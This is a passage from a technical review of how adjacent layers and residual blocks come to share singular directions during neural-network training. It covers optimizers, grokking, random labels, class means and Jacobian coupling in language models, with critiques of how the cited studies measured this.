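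The conservation law requires both layers to move at minus their gradients, because W′ᵀ(dW′/dt) equals (dW/dt)Wᵀ only in that case. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) proves that the conserved quantities then depend on time, and that momentum usually leaves linear networks with fewer of them and ReLU networks with none. Adam scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, which disturbs the symmetry under rotation. In numerical tests of a continuous version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantity for a two-layer linear network, except when each layer has a single weight, where the difference between the weights' absolute values stays constant.

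Muon replaces the singular values of each gradient matrix with ones, so every direction gets a step of the same size. In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) find that once two linear layers have aligned, all their gains grow at the same rate. Muon conserves √(W′ᵀW′) − √(WWᵀ), the difference between gains instead of squared gains, only after the layers have aligned. Weak modes reach their targets first, the reverse of the order under gradient flow. Muon's solutions approach balance as the starting weights shrink, because the layers align sooner and have less time to become imbalanced. This held in eight of nine combinations of matrix shape and Muon variant. The exception was a rectangular 50 by 20 target learned from random batches with momentum, where the loss reached its minimum but the imbalance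 stayed large however small the starting weights were. Rhee and colleagues conjecture that the two layers' gradients have different proportions of noise because their shapes differ, so the layers grow at different speeds.

### How long practical networks remember their starting weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scale of the initial weights still matters after training in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained a nine-layer residual network on small colour photographs using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128. As they increased the initial scale 25-fold, test accuracy fell from 85.0% to 58.6%, even though every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference.

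Raising the learning rate to 0.01 and adding a weight decay of 0.01 reduced the spread in accuracy to 0.3 percentage points. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam at the original learning rate. A standard SGD recipe with momentum, weight decay and a learning rate of 0.1 eliminated the spread.

Das and colleagues explain these results using sums over training. Forgetting through weight decay depends on λ times the sum of the learning rates, and forgetting through noise depends on the sum of their squares divided by the batch size. The first quantity also controls the decay of the imbalance matrix. If the learning rate peaks at 0.01 and falls gradually over about 100,000 steps, a weight decay of 0.01 would shrink the imbalance between two adjacent linear layers more than ten-thousandfold. With a peak of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the imbalance would shrink by only about 1%. The experiments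 tracked accuracy and the overall size of the weights in a network with ReLUs and normalisation, so they show which training recipes erase the initial scale but not whether adjacent layers aligned.

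## Alignment measured in convolutional, recurrent and transformer weights

Adjacent weight matrices in practical networks align much less than linear theory predicts. Yunis and colleagues tracked four kinds of network and found only faint signs of alignment under ordinary training settings. They saw clearer alignment under very strong weight decay, in small networks trained on arithmetic, and in networks trained on true labels instead of random ones. These results are easy to misread without knowing the value each measure would take for unrelated layers.

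### Measures and chance levels

An alignment matrix for two layers of width 512 has more than 260,000 entries. Yunis and colleagues therefore plot only the first 100 entries on its diagonal, |uᵢ·v′ᵢ|, over the course of training. They use the mean of the first ten as a single score for the pair.

Two unrelated directions in d dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.10 in 64 dimensions, 0.035 in 512 and 0.0125 in 4,096. The mean of ten such cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.008 in 512 dimensions, so a score of 0.1 there would be well above chance, though still far from 1. In 64 dimensions, the same score would be at chance level. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between layers of different widths.

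The diagonal also requires the ranks to match, but subspace overlap does not. It takes the top k output directions of one layer and the top k input directions of the next, adds all k² squared cosines and divides by k. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and k/d on average if they are unrelated, which is about 0.02 for ten directions in 512 dimensions. If two layers share a ten-dimensional space but their singular vectors point in random directions within it, the overlap is 1 while the mean diagonal cosine is only about 0.26.

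Close singular values can cause this kind of disagreement. Compare these two matrices:

| Matrix | Rows |
|---|---|
| First | (1.00, 0) and (0, 0.99) |
| Second | (1.00, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) |

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, yet their top directions are about 32 degrees apart (cosine 0.85). If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would turn the top direction by about half a degree. In every case, each matrix's two directions span the same plane. A trained matrix has many weak directions with nearly equal gains, so low cosines far down the diagonal are weak evidence of misalignment.

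David Yunis's 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, revises and extends the 2024 paper. The thesis shows the full alignment matrix for one fully connected image classifier, where most of the signal is on the diagonal. This suggests that measuring only the diagonal misses little in that network, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of the other architectures.

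### Pairing up layers that have different shapes

A convolutional layer's weights have four dimensions: output channels, input channels, filter height and filter width. Yunis and colleagues flatten them into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column for each combination of input channel and filter position. With 512 input channels and 3 by 3 filters, an input direction has 4,608 components, but an output direction of the previous layer has only 512. To compare the two, they keep only the 512 components at the centre of the filter. They also tried the other positions, and the edges aligned less well on average.

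Using only the centre slice changes the scale of the score. If an input direction weights all nine positions equally, its centre slice has a length of one third. Without rescaling, the score then can't exceed 0.33 even if the channels match perfectly, and the score expected by chance falls to about 0.012. The scores also don't test the theorem on convolutions discussed earlier, because the flattened matrix describes how the filters act on a single patch of the image, while the theorem concerns the much larger matrix for the whole image.

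The recurrent network in the study is an LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory between steps. Each layer has an input matrix for the signal from the layer below and a hidden matrix for its own output from the previous step. Yunis and colleagues compare each layer's input matrix with the input and hidden matrices of neighbouring layers. Each LSTM matrix is a stack of four smaller matrices, and they report the highest alignment among the four.

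Choosing the best-aligned quarter and choosing the centre of the filter both favour higher alignment scores, so the low scores for recurrent and convolutional networks are more convincing.

For transformers they compare five kinds of pair, ignoring the skip connections:

| Pair | What lies between the two matrices |
|---|---|
| Query and key | Nothing nonlinear |
| Value and output | A weighted average over positions |
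| Attention output and first feed-forward matrix | A skip connection and usually normalisation |
| First and second feed-forward matrices | A nonlinear function |
| Second feed-forward matrix and next attention layer | A skip connection and usually normalisation |

They calculate the first two separately for each attention head and then average over the heads. These are the two kinds of pair that obey the full conservation law.

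### An early test on AlexNet

Ji and Telgarsky followed their 2018 proof for linear classifiers with an experiment on AlexNet, an image classifier whose convolutional layers lead into three fully connected ones. They trained it with SGD on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For each fully connected layer, they measured the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one and reaches its minimum when all the singular values are equal.

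The ratios were much larger than their minimum values, both with standard starting weights and with random weights scaled to give all three layers the same norm. Ji and Telgarsky describe this as a reduced form of the alignment phenomenon. The minimum is a weak baseline, however, because the gains of a random matrix are not equal:

| Shape of the layer | Minimum ratio | Typical ratio for random normal weights |
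|---|---|---|
| 1,024 by 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 4,096 by 10 | 0.316 | 0.33 |

A more serious problem is that the ratio describes one matrix at a time. The experiment shows that the gains became concentrated, but with ReLUs between the layers, the top singular directions of adjacent layers could still be at any angle to each other.

### Four networks trained in ordinary ways

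Yunis and colleagues took most of their training settings from earlier work and averaged the results over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient step.

| Network | Task | Training | Pair shown in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | SGD with momentum, 164 epochs | 11th and 12th convolutional layers |
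| UNet, a convolutional network with skip connections | Generating handwritten digits | AdamW, 100 epochs | 3rd and 4th convolutional layers |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Speech recognition | AdamW, 50 epochs | Input matrices of the 3rd and 4th layers |
| Transformer with 12 layers | Predicting Wikipedia text | AdamW | Feed-forward matrices of the 8th layer |

None of the networks started with aligned layers, as expected from random weights. Shortly after training began, a small amount of alignment appeared in the top ranks of the layer pairs shown in detail, then became more diffuse. There was no clear common trend across the rest of each network. The LSTM had a weak alignment signal around the first epoch.

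The transformer's scores formed bands when plotted by depth, which Yunis and colleagues attribute to alignment between query and key matrices. The conservation law makes this plausible, but some banding would appear even with random weights. The transformer has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so each head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions and a chance level of 0.10. For pairs outside the heads, the chance level is at most 0.03. Value and output matrices have the same chance level as queries and keys, so they are a useful control. If only the query-key pairs score higher, chance can't fully explain the bands.

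The summary of these results changed between the 2024 paper and the thesis. The paper reports that a weak signal of alignment "develops" and compares it to a theoretical result for linear networks with whitened inputs. The thesis reports that the signal "develops and disappears" and stresses how far these networks are from the theory. According to its chapter summary, the matrices lose rank without displaying alignment between neighbouring layers, but the chapter's introduction still reports alignment in the top ranks that varies with the setting. Both versions describe the plots in almost the same way, so the change seems to be mostly one of emphasis. All of these statements are consistent with weak, temporary alignment of the strongest directions.

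### Strong directions without matching neighbours

Effective rank fell during training in nearly every matrix of all four networks, despite the lack of alignment between layers. The balanced linear theory predicts this fall, but explains it partly by alignment, so something else must contribute in practical networks.

Yunis and colleagues also removed the weaker half of the singular directions from every matrix except the last, all at once and without retraining. The loss stayed close to that of the full network, while removing the stronger half instead did far more damage. This limits how misaligned the layers can be, because removing the weak halves would block any important signal that left one layer along a strong direction and entered the next along a weak one. The important signals must therefore travel mostly within the strong halves, even if no single direction matches its counterpart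 in the next layer.

Further experiments compared each matrix with the same matrix at other points in training or in other runs. The top singular directions settled earlier in training than the weak ones. They also largely survived magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. Yunis and colleagues kept the 5% of VGG-16's weights that were largest at the end of training, reset them to their values at epoch 4 and retrained only those. The top directions developed much as they had in the full network. Random pruning with the same number of weights per layer preserved far fewer of the top directions, and the network then learned little more. An LSTM with 25% of its weights remaining behaved similarly.

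In another experiment, they copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders. If they made the copies late enough in training, they could average the final weights without raising the loss, and the copies shared their top singular directions. Networks with different starting weights shared almost none of these directions, and averaging them raised the loss. When they added enough random noise to the weights at epoch 4, the copies no longer shared these directions and could not be averaged without raising the loss. The top singular directions therefore depend on the starting weights as well as the data and architecture.

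### What strengthens alignment

Yunis and colleagues repeated the four experiments with different amounts of weight decay. Weight decay favours aligned layers because they need smaller weights overall to produce the same function. More weight decay lowered the effective rank in every architecture. It also raised the highest alignment scores, but tight alignment appeared mainly in the transformer trained with a weight decay coefficient of 10. In that transformer, the feed-forward matrices were also tightly aligned, despite the nonlinear function between them.

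That setting is far from ordinary practice. At the transformer's peak learning rate of 0.0006, a weight decay coefficient of 10 shrinks every weight by 0.6% per step, enough to halve it in about 115 steps if gradient updates don't offset the decay. With the usual coefficient of 0.1, halving would take about 11,500 steps. Too much weight decay made the weights collapse towards zero, and the amount that caused this varied with the architecture and task.

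In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the layers aligned slightly more strongly when Yunis and colleagues scaled down the default starting weights, by factors of up to 1,000. Linear theory predicts an effect in this direction. The evidence on learning rates is less clear. According to the text of the thesis, alignment was strongest at a rate of 0.01 and weaker at 0.001 and 0.1, but according to the caption to the same plots, alignment increases with the learning rate.

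The thesis also examines checkpoints saved throughout the training of Pythia language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the seventh layer's feed-forward block, only the top singular direction aligned, and it did so much later in the largest model. The weak background cosines were smaller in the larger models, as expected from their greater width.

The largest model nonetheless had higher alignment scores in all its layers. The thesis suggests that lower background noise may explain this, but greater width lowers the chance level, which would lower the scores of unrelated layers. The increase is therefore better evidence of real alignment than the thesis suggests, although it comes from one family of models.

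### Alignment during grokking

Small networks sometimes fit their training data early but perform badly on new examples until a sudden improvement much later, a pattern researchers call grokking. Yunis and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number. They tracked alignment between the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, and the first attention matrix.

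| Share of examples used for training | Weight decay | Performance on new examples | Weights and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Stayed poor | No low-rank solution or matching alignment |
| 30% | 1.0 | Improved suddenly, late in training | Rank fell at the same time; alignment began early |
| 70% | None | Improved gradually | Lower rank, with alignment in the top ranks |
| 90% | None | Good | Low rank from the beginning, with alignment in the top ranks |

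In the second row, alignment appeared first in the middle of the diagonal and then moved towards its top. The directions that eventually dominated the network were therefore already aligned while their gains were still modest. Measuring only the top few ranks would have missed this early stage.

The last two rows show that alignment doesn't require weight decay. In the 90% case, many singular values stayed above 1 and the weights had a much larger norm than in the network that grokked, yet the top ranks still aligned. Across the four rows, alignment, low rank and good performance tend to occur together, but this doesn't establish whether one causes another.

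The thesis's second case is a 12-layer fully connected ReLU network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. The rank again fell when performance on new digits improved, but alignment between the first two layers did not move up the diagonal. The alignment pattern in the transformer therefore doesn't appear in every case of grokking.

### True and random labels

Large networks can memorise training data even when the labels are random. Yunis and colleagues used this to separate memorisation from learning that generalises. They trained two copies of a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Both reached zero training error.

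With true labels, the middle layers aligned and stayed aligned throughout training, even with ReLUs between the layers and no weight decay. The random-label network's middle layers aligned at first but then lost their alignment, and they ended with a much higher effective rank than those of the true-label network.

The random-label network passes enough information to classify every training image, so alignment can't be generally necessary for passing signals from input to output. Yunis and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary, but it may instead be specific to signals that many images share.

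The thesis repeats the comparison with VGG-16 and an LSTM. The results were qualitatively similar, but the alignment was weaker, and the LSTM could not fit all of its random labels. The VGG-16 result is in some tension with the earlier experiment, in which alignment faded even though the labels were true. That run used weight decay and lowered the learning rate in stages, while the label experiment used no weight decay and a constant learning rate. Either difference could matter, and a fair test would change one at a time.

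### Softmax temperature

Most classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the network's outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. In *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found that training at high temperature produced strong alignment in a network that otherwise had almost none.

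At a high temperature, the initial probabilities are nearly uniform, so every example starts with a loss close to the logarithm of the number of classes. To reduce the loss, the network has to make its logits much larger. The logits are WA, where W is the last layer's weight matrix and A holds that layer's incoming activations, with one column per example. Their norm can grow because the singular values of W or A grow, or because the input directions of W turn towards the leading directions of A. When this happens in several layers, the effect multiplies with depth.

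In a fully connected network with eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on CIFAR-10, only the top direction aligned at first. Around epoch 8, two more aligned and their singular values in the activations began to grow. Most of the other directions stayed nearly perpendicular. The plotted value is the largest cosine among the top 15 directions, averaged over layers, so its chance level is higher than a mean cosine's would be. For two unrelated sets of 15 directions in 2,048 dimensions, the largest of the 225 cosines would be about 0.07. In an 18-layer residual network trained on photographs from 100 classes, high temperature also strengthened alignment, particularly in the last layer.

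These experiments compare each layer's weights with the activations that feed it, not with the previous layer's weights. If the first layer only rotates its input, all its gains are equal and it has no preferred output direction. Its activations will still have a strongest direction if the input data do, and the next layer can align with that direction. With ReLUs, all activations are zero or positive, so their top direction is usually close to the average activation. Alignment with it may partly mean that the next layer responds to this average.

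The result still fits the linear theory in one respect. Dividing the logits by a temperature affects the loss in the same way as starting with smaller network outputs. The weights must then grow more before the network fits the data, which favours alignment in linear networks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained the fully connected network without weight decay, so weight decay doesn't explain its alignment.

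### Class means as a common cause

Adjacent layers may also align because both follow the same structure in the data. In a classifier, the activations for each class may cluster around their mean. If two adjacent layers each map the class means at their input to the class means at their output, then the first layer's output directions and the second layer's input directions are built from the same vectors, the class means of the activations between them.

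In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2026) analyse a model in which this happens exactly. The model has several linear layers on top of features optimised freely for each example, and its loss is squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights and features. There are K equally large classes, and each layer has at least K units. If the penalty is not too strong, every global minimum of the loss shows deep neural collapse, in which all examples of a class have the same activations and the class means are at right angles and equally long.

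The form of the weights follows from the gradient. At a minimum, the gradient of the data loss must cancel the gradient of the penalty, which is proportional to W. Garrod and Keating calculate the data gradient explicitly. With m_c and m′_c as the class means entering and leaving a layer, scaled to length one, the result implies

W = σ Σ_c m′_c m_cᵀ

where the sum runs over the classes. Since the class means are at right angles, this is a singular value decomposition. The next layer has the m′_c as its input directions, so the two layers align. The gain σ is the same in every layer. With 5,000 examples per class, four layers and a very weak penalty, it is about 2.3.

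In the linear model, the weight penalty would balance the layers for any data. The class means explain which directions the layers share. They also suggest how alignment could survive a ReLU, which leaves a class mean unchanged if none of its entries is negative. Class means without negative entries can be orthogonal only if each class activates a separate set of units. Garrod and Keating extend their results to ReLU layers, where deep neural collapse often emerges in training although it is not always the best solution.

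The usual alignment score would largely fail to detect this structure because all K gains are equal. With ten classes, two perfectly matched layers could score as low as the pair with a shared ten-dimensional space described above. Real class means are not perfectly regular, so the gains differ somewhat, but a low diagonal score in a classifier still doesn't rule out this kind of alignment.

The random-label experiment is a useful test of the explanation. The model treats features as free variables, so it predicts the same solution for random labels as for true ones, with aligned layers in both cases. Yunis and colleagues found alignment at the end of training only with true labels, which contradicts the model taken literally. However, their fully connected network had no weight decay and had to compute its features from actual images, so the model's assumptions didn't hold.

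A looser version of this explanation fits better. Images of the same true class have features in common, so class means can differ even in the early and middle layers. With random labels, each class is a random sample of about 5,000 images, so its mean differs from the overall mean by only about 1.4% of the typical spread between images. The middle layers then have almost no class structure to share, and the network must separate individual images before it can group them. This would account for both the higher rank and the eventual loss of alignment.

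This explanation doesn't account for the alignment that random-label networks show early in training. That alignment must come from something other than the classes, perhaps the average image or the directions in which images vary most. It also doesn't apply directly to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens and usually have far fewer dimensions than that. For classifiers, a direct test would compare each layer's singular vectors with its class means at several points in training, once with true labels and once with random ones.

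## Alignment between the blocks of residual networks and large language models

In networks with skip connections, all the blocks add to the same vector, so a block can respond to what any earlier block added, not just the one before it. In trained image classifiers and language models, different blocks come to share input directions, and they also come to share output directions. In the image classifiers, the shared input and output directions also coincide, so each block amplifies what the last one added. In the three language models that researchers have checked, a block's strongest output directions overlap little with the next block's strongest input directions, often no more than expected by chance.

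### One running total

A residual network carries a list of numbers h from its first block to its last. Each block computes something from h and adds the result:

h_next = h + f(h)

In transformers, researchers call this list the residual stream, and they describe blocks as reading from it and writing to it. For a small change in h, the block acts as the matrix I + R, where R is the block Jacobian and the identity matrix I represents the skip connection. The sum I + R is the full Jacobian. Two blocks in a row then give

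(I + R′)(I + R) = I + R + R′ + R′R

Without skip connections, only R′R would remain, and the signal would have to pass through both blocks. With them, the angle between the first block's output directions and the second's input directions affects only R′R. If that term is zero, both blocks still contribute to the result. The second block may be acting on the original input, or on something a block ten layers earlier added.

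The expansion also shows when the order of two blocks matters. Swapping them only replaces R′R with RR′, so to a first approximation order matters only if one block responds to what the other adds. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) used this to solve a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had shuffled the layers of a 48-block network. Sorting the blocks by the average size of what they add gave a mean squared error of 0.037 on normalised outputs. Then 122 swaps of neighbouring blocks restored the exact order, so the blocks' effects on each other, though small, were large enough to reveal the sequence.

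### Shared directions in image classifiers

Li and Papyan found the shared directions in classifiers with 16 residual blocks, trained on five image datasets. Some networks had fully connected blocks of width 512, and others had convolutional blocks with 64 or 128 channels. For individual training images, they computed every block's Jacobian and tested whether the top singular vectors of one block diagonalised the Jacobians of the others. After training, the vectors nearly always did, even with the left and right vectors swapped, but this pattern was absent before training.

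The number of shared directions depended on the number of classes. In a fully connected network trained on ten classes, the ten largest gains of each block were much larger than the next ten, and networks trained on four, six or eight classes aligned in correspondingly fewer directions. This fits the class-mean explanation from the previous section. In language models, the number of classes doesn't limit the number of shared directions, because the "classes" are possible next tokens, which outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream.

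The largest gain also fell with depth. Counting from the block where alignment begins, the i-th block had a top gain of about 1/i. If all the blocks share one direction u, as both input and output, then block i multiplies the amount of u in the signal by 1 + 1/i. The running product is

2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … = 2, 3, 4, …

so every block adds the same amount. An image's representation should then move along a straight line in equal steps, which is roughly what Li and Papyan observed.

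Li and Papyan also offer a theory for two classes, which treats the block Jacobians as free variables and minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the Jacobians' squared entries. In one of the best solutions, every block has a single nonzero gain, and it both responds to and adds along the same direction u. This uses small gains efficiently because they compound. Sixteen such blocks with a gain of 0.1 amplify u by 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6. If each block instead responded to a direction v and added along a perpendicular direction u, an input of length one along v would grow to a length of only 1.9. The theory predicts equal gains in all the blocks, whereas the measured gains fall with depth. Li and Papyan attribute the difference to the inputs at which the Jacobians are evaluated, since the theory describes inputs on the boundary between the classes and most measurements used training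 images.

The networks' training settings probably favoured alignment. The convolutional networks had a weight decay of 0.1 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which together shrink every weight by 1% per step. This decay is stronger than the one that produced tight alignment in Yunis and colleagues' transformer. Li and Papyan report that strong decay reinforces alignment without harming accuracy, although the fully connected networks classified only 58% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88% for the convolutional ones. Skipping random blocks during training (stochastic depth) also strengthened alignment.

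When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections, the shared directions disappeared. They used 8 blocks for this comparison because 16-block networks without skip connections failed to train. The result shows that same-side coupling requires skip connections, as expected, since only a skip connection forces a block's input and output to use the same axes. It doesn't show that output-to-input alignment between adjacent blocks also disappears. In the small digit classifiers of Jeong and colleagues, that alignment was higher without skip connections, although the version without them also used a different nonlinearity.

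### Coupling in language models

Aubry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 30 language models from at least eight organisations. They computed each block's Jacobian, excluding the skip connection, at the tokens of real prompts. In trained models, the top singular vectors of one block approximately diagonalised the Jacobians of other blocks. The same held between different tokens in a prompt, though less consistently for Jacobians describing one token's effect on another. Untrained models showed no such alignment between blocks or between tokens.

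Unlike image classifiers, the language models had top gains that followed no consistent trend with depth, and their representations tended to grow exponentially from block to block instead of moving in equal steps.

In the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling started low and rose throughout training. It also became more local, with neighbouring blocks coupled more strongly than distant ones. Across models, average coupling explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores (R² = 0.8), more than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the width did.

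Longer training on more data could raise both coupling and benchmark scores, so the correlation between them can't show that coupling makes a model better. The Pythia models saw 0.3 trillion tokens and scored between 33 and 39 on the benchmarks, while Llama 3 8B saw 15 trillion and scored 62. The models also aren't independent data points, since the sample includes several sizes and fine-tuned versions from the same families. Aubry and colleagues found an even stronger correlation (R² = 0.93) between coupling and accuracy in small image transformers, but the data came from checkpoints of three training runs, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a loss term that rewards coupling.

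The score has a further weakness. For a Jacobian J with top K gains s₁ to s_K, collected in the diagonal matrix S, it is

coupling = 1 − ‖U′ᵀJV′ − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

where U′ and V′ hold the other block's top K output and input directions. If the two blocks' directions are unrelated, U′ᵀJV′ is close to zero, but the score isn't. With ten equal gains it is about 0.68. With 410 equal gains, a tenth of the width of a typical model and the proportion used for the benchmark correlation, it is about 0.95. If one gain dwarfs the others, it is close to 0. A model could therefore score higher simply because its gains are more even. The plots of U′ᵀJV′ don't have this problem, and they show clear diagonals only after training. They are better evidence that coupling exists than the R² is that it matters.

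### Overlap between one block's output and the next block's input

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested whether adjacent blocks in three language models connect through their strongest directions. They computed the subspace overlap between the top 64 output directions of one block and the top 64 input directions of the next. The overlap expected by chance is 64 divided by the width. The table shows the average over all adjacent pairs.

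| Model | Chance | Full Jacobians | Skip connection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.025 | 0.016 | Modest rise in late blocks |

For full Jacobians, the overlap was close to chance almost everywhere, with a small spike at the last block of each trained model. With the skip connection removed, Llama's overlap was only 1.2 times chance, but OLMo's rose to 3.8 times chance, with values between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. OLMo's overlap was exactly at chance before training, so training must have produced the alignment. The alignment is still weak, because even at an overlap of 0.15, 85% of the squared length of the first block's top output directions lies outside the next block's top input space.

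The figures with the skip connection removed are more informative, because full Jacobians can make alignment look either stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose a block responds only to the component of its input along one direction and adds 0.2 times that component along a perpendicular direction. Adding the identity turns the block's strongest input and output directions to roughly halfway between those two original directions. The next table gives the cosine between the first block's strongest output direction and the second's strongest input direction.

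| Two adjacent blocks | Block Jacobians | Full Jacobians |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond to v and add along u | 0 | 0.995 |
| The first adds along u; the second responds to u and adds along a third direction | 1 | 0.55 |

The full Jacobians look almost perfectly aligned in the first row, even though what the first block adds has no effect on the second block's output. They look less aligned in the second row, where the second block responds to exactly what the first block adds.

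### How strong coupling and low overlap can both occur

The findings of Aubry and colleagues do not necessarily conflict with those of Fernando and Guitchounts. Coupling compares blocks' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, so coupled blocks need not respond to what their neighbours add. If two blocks have identical input directions and identical output directions, the overlap between one block's outputs and the other's inputs must equal the overlap between either block's own outputs and inputs.

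Fernando and Guitchounts also measured this own-block overlap. For full Jacobians in Llama, it rises from 0.04 near the start of the network to about 0.70 near the end, mostly because the skip connection makes up a growing share of the Jacobian. Without the skip connection, it stays below about 0.20 in every block. The input and output directions of Llama's blocks are therefore mostly different, so neighbouring blocks can be strongly coupled and still have low overlap. The coupling is probably not perfect, however, because in any block where the own-block overlap is close to 0.20, perfect coupling would produce an equally high overlap with the next block, about ten times Llama's average of 0.019.

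Aubry and colleagues define the matrix V′ᵀJU′, which Li and Papyan used for image classifiers and which is diagonal when input and output directions coincide. Computing it could have tested this directly, but they report results only for the same-side version. To explain why representations grow exponentially along fairly straight paths, they assume that the input and output directions are equal and write each block Jacobian as USUᵀ, which has an own-block overlap of 1. The measurements in Llama suggest that this assumption is wrong for that model, at least for its top 64 directions.

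They also suggest that coupling explains why language models tolerate the removal or reordering of blocks. It may, but this tolerance does not show whether one block's output feeds into another. If two blocks share a single input direction and a single output direction, their Jacobians commute, so the order of the blocks makes no difference. This is true whether the input and output directions coincide or are perpendicular.

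The two groups also computed their Jacobians differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Aubry and colleagues kept the whole prompt and analysed each prompt's Jacobians separately. Fernando and Guitchounts took the activation of the last token in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and passed it through each block as if it were the only token in the text. They then averaged the 1,000 Jacobians and decomposed the average.

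Averaging can hide alignment that varies from prompt to prompt. As an extreme case, suppose that on each of 1,000 prompts the first block adds along one direction and the second responds to exactly that direction, but the directions for different prompts are perpendicular. The overlap of the top directions is then 1 for each prompt. The averaged Jacobians, however, would each have 1,000 equal gains, so the choice of their "top 64" directions would be arbitrary, and the overlap would be about 0.064.

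Using a single token removes another possible source of alignment, because attention has only one position to use and the query and key matrices have no effect. The measurements therefore can't show whether one block influences where the next one attends, though later work on attention heads addresses this question. The obvious next experiment is to compute the output-to-input overlap for individual prompts, with full context and without the skip connection.

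### How a deep stack narrows without aligned neighbours

The product of all the blocks' full Jacobians describes how a small change at the start of the network affects its final state. In Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts found that this product has an effective rank of 6.7, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The last block's Jacobian alone has an effective rank of 436. The product's effective rank was 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo.

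A few directions can dominate even if neighbouring blocks are not aligned. Take 32 two-dimensional layers that each have gains of 2 and 1. If all the layers are aligned, their product amplifies one direction 2³² times as much as the other, a factor of about four billion. If there is an independent random rotation between each pair of neighbours, the factor is typically on the order of 100, because some input still passes through more strong directions than weak ones and this advantage compounds across layers.

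Haas and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks without skip connections. They consider a product of L square matrices with independent, normally distributed entries and random on-off gates like those of a ReLU network. As L grows, each of the leading singular values sᵢ settles into its own exponential rate:

(1/L) ln sᵢ → γᵢ, with γ₁ > γ₂ > γ₃ > …

The ratio of each leading singular value to the one before it therefore tends to zero. The matrices are untrained, and neighbouring ones are unrelated by construction.

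The theorem concerns the limit of infinite depth, and the width determines how quickly the product approaches it. With all the gates on, the rates of neighbouring singular values differ by about 1/(2n), where n is the width. For 32 layers of width 4,096, the formula puts the second singular value at 99.6% of the first and the median one at about 1/65,000 of it. A random product of this size suppresses most directions but leaves many of the strongest ones at similar strength.

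A second theorem concerns the singular vectors of the product AB, where A is the later part and B the earlier part. If A's leading singular values are far apart, AB has almost the same leading output directions as A alone, for nearly any fixed B. Geometrically, A maps a sphere to a very long, thin ellipsoid, and moderately distorting the sphere first barely changes the direction of the ellipsoid's longest axis.

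Haas and colleagues tested this on random networks of width 128 without gates. They compared the output directions of the second half of the network with those of the whole network, using a correlation that equals 1 when each direction matches the one of the same rank. The correlation was 0.26 for 2 layers, 0.49 for 10 and 0.84 for 20. Training a ten-layer gated network on handwritten digits strengthened the agreement and extended it to shorter partial products. This kind of alignment holds between long stretches of a network and the whole network, even though the cosines between adjacent weight matrices can remain at chance level throughout.

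Random multiplication doesn't fully explain the low effective rank of the Jacobian product in trained language models, because skip connections keep each full Jacobian of an untrained network close to the identity. In untrained OLMo, the effective rank of the whole product was about 326, and training reduced it roughly eightfold. The true reduction could be larger, because the calculation kept only 512 directions at each step, which limited the untrained value.

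In a control experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts measured how much of the narrowing depends on relations between blocks. They gave each block's full Jacobian an independent random orientation. This preserves the block's gains and the angles between its input and output directions, but destroys any alignment with neighbouring blocks.

| Model | Effective rank as trained | With random orientations |
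|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 305 |

The trained values differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate calculation. In Llama, most of the narrowing remains when the blocks' directions are unrelated, but in OLMo it nearly disappears. OLMo is also the model in which adjacent blocks overlapped more than expected by chance, so the two results are consistent, although two models are too few to establish a pattern.

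In the example where a block responds to v and adds along u, the full Jacobian's eigenvalues all equal 1, but its gains range from 0.90 to 1.10, only because u and v are different directions. In another intervention, Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of every Jacobian that creates this kind of difference between eigenvalues and gains, and left the eigenvalues unchanged. The effective rank of Llama's product rose from 7.1 to 45, and those of the other two trained models rose by similar proportions. The mismatch between a block's own input and output directions, which keeps neighbouring blocks from feeding each other, thus also helps to lower the product's effective rank.

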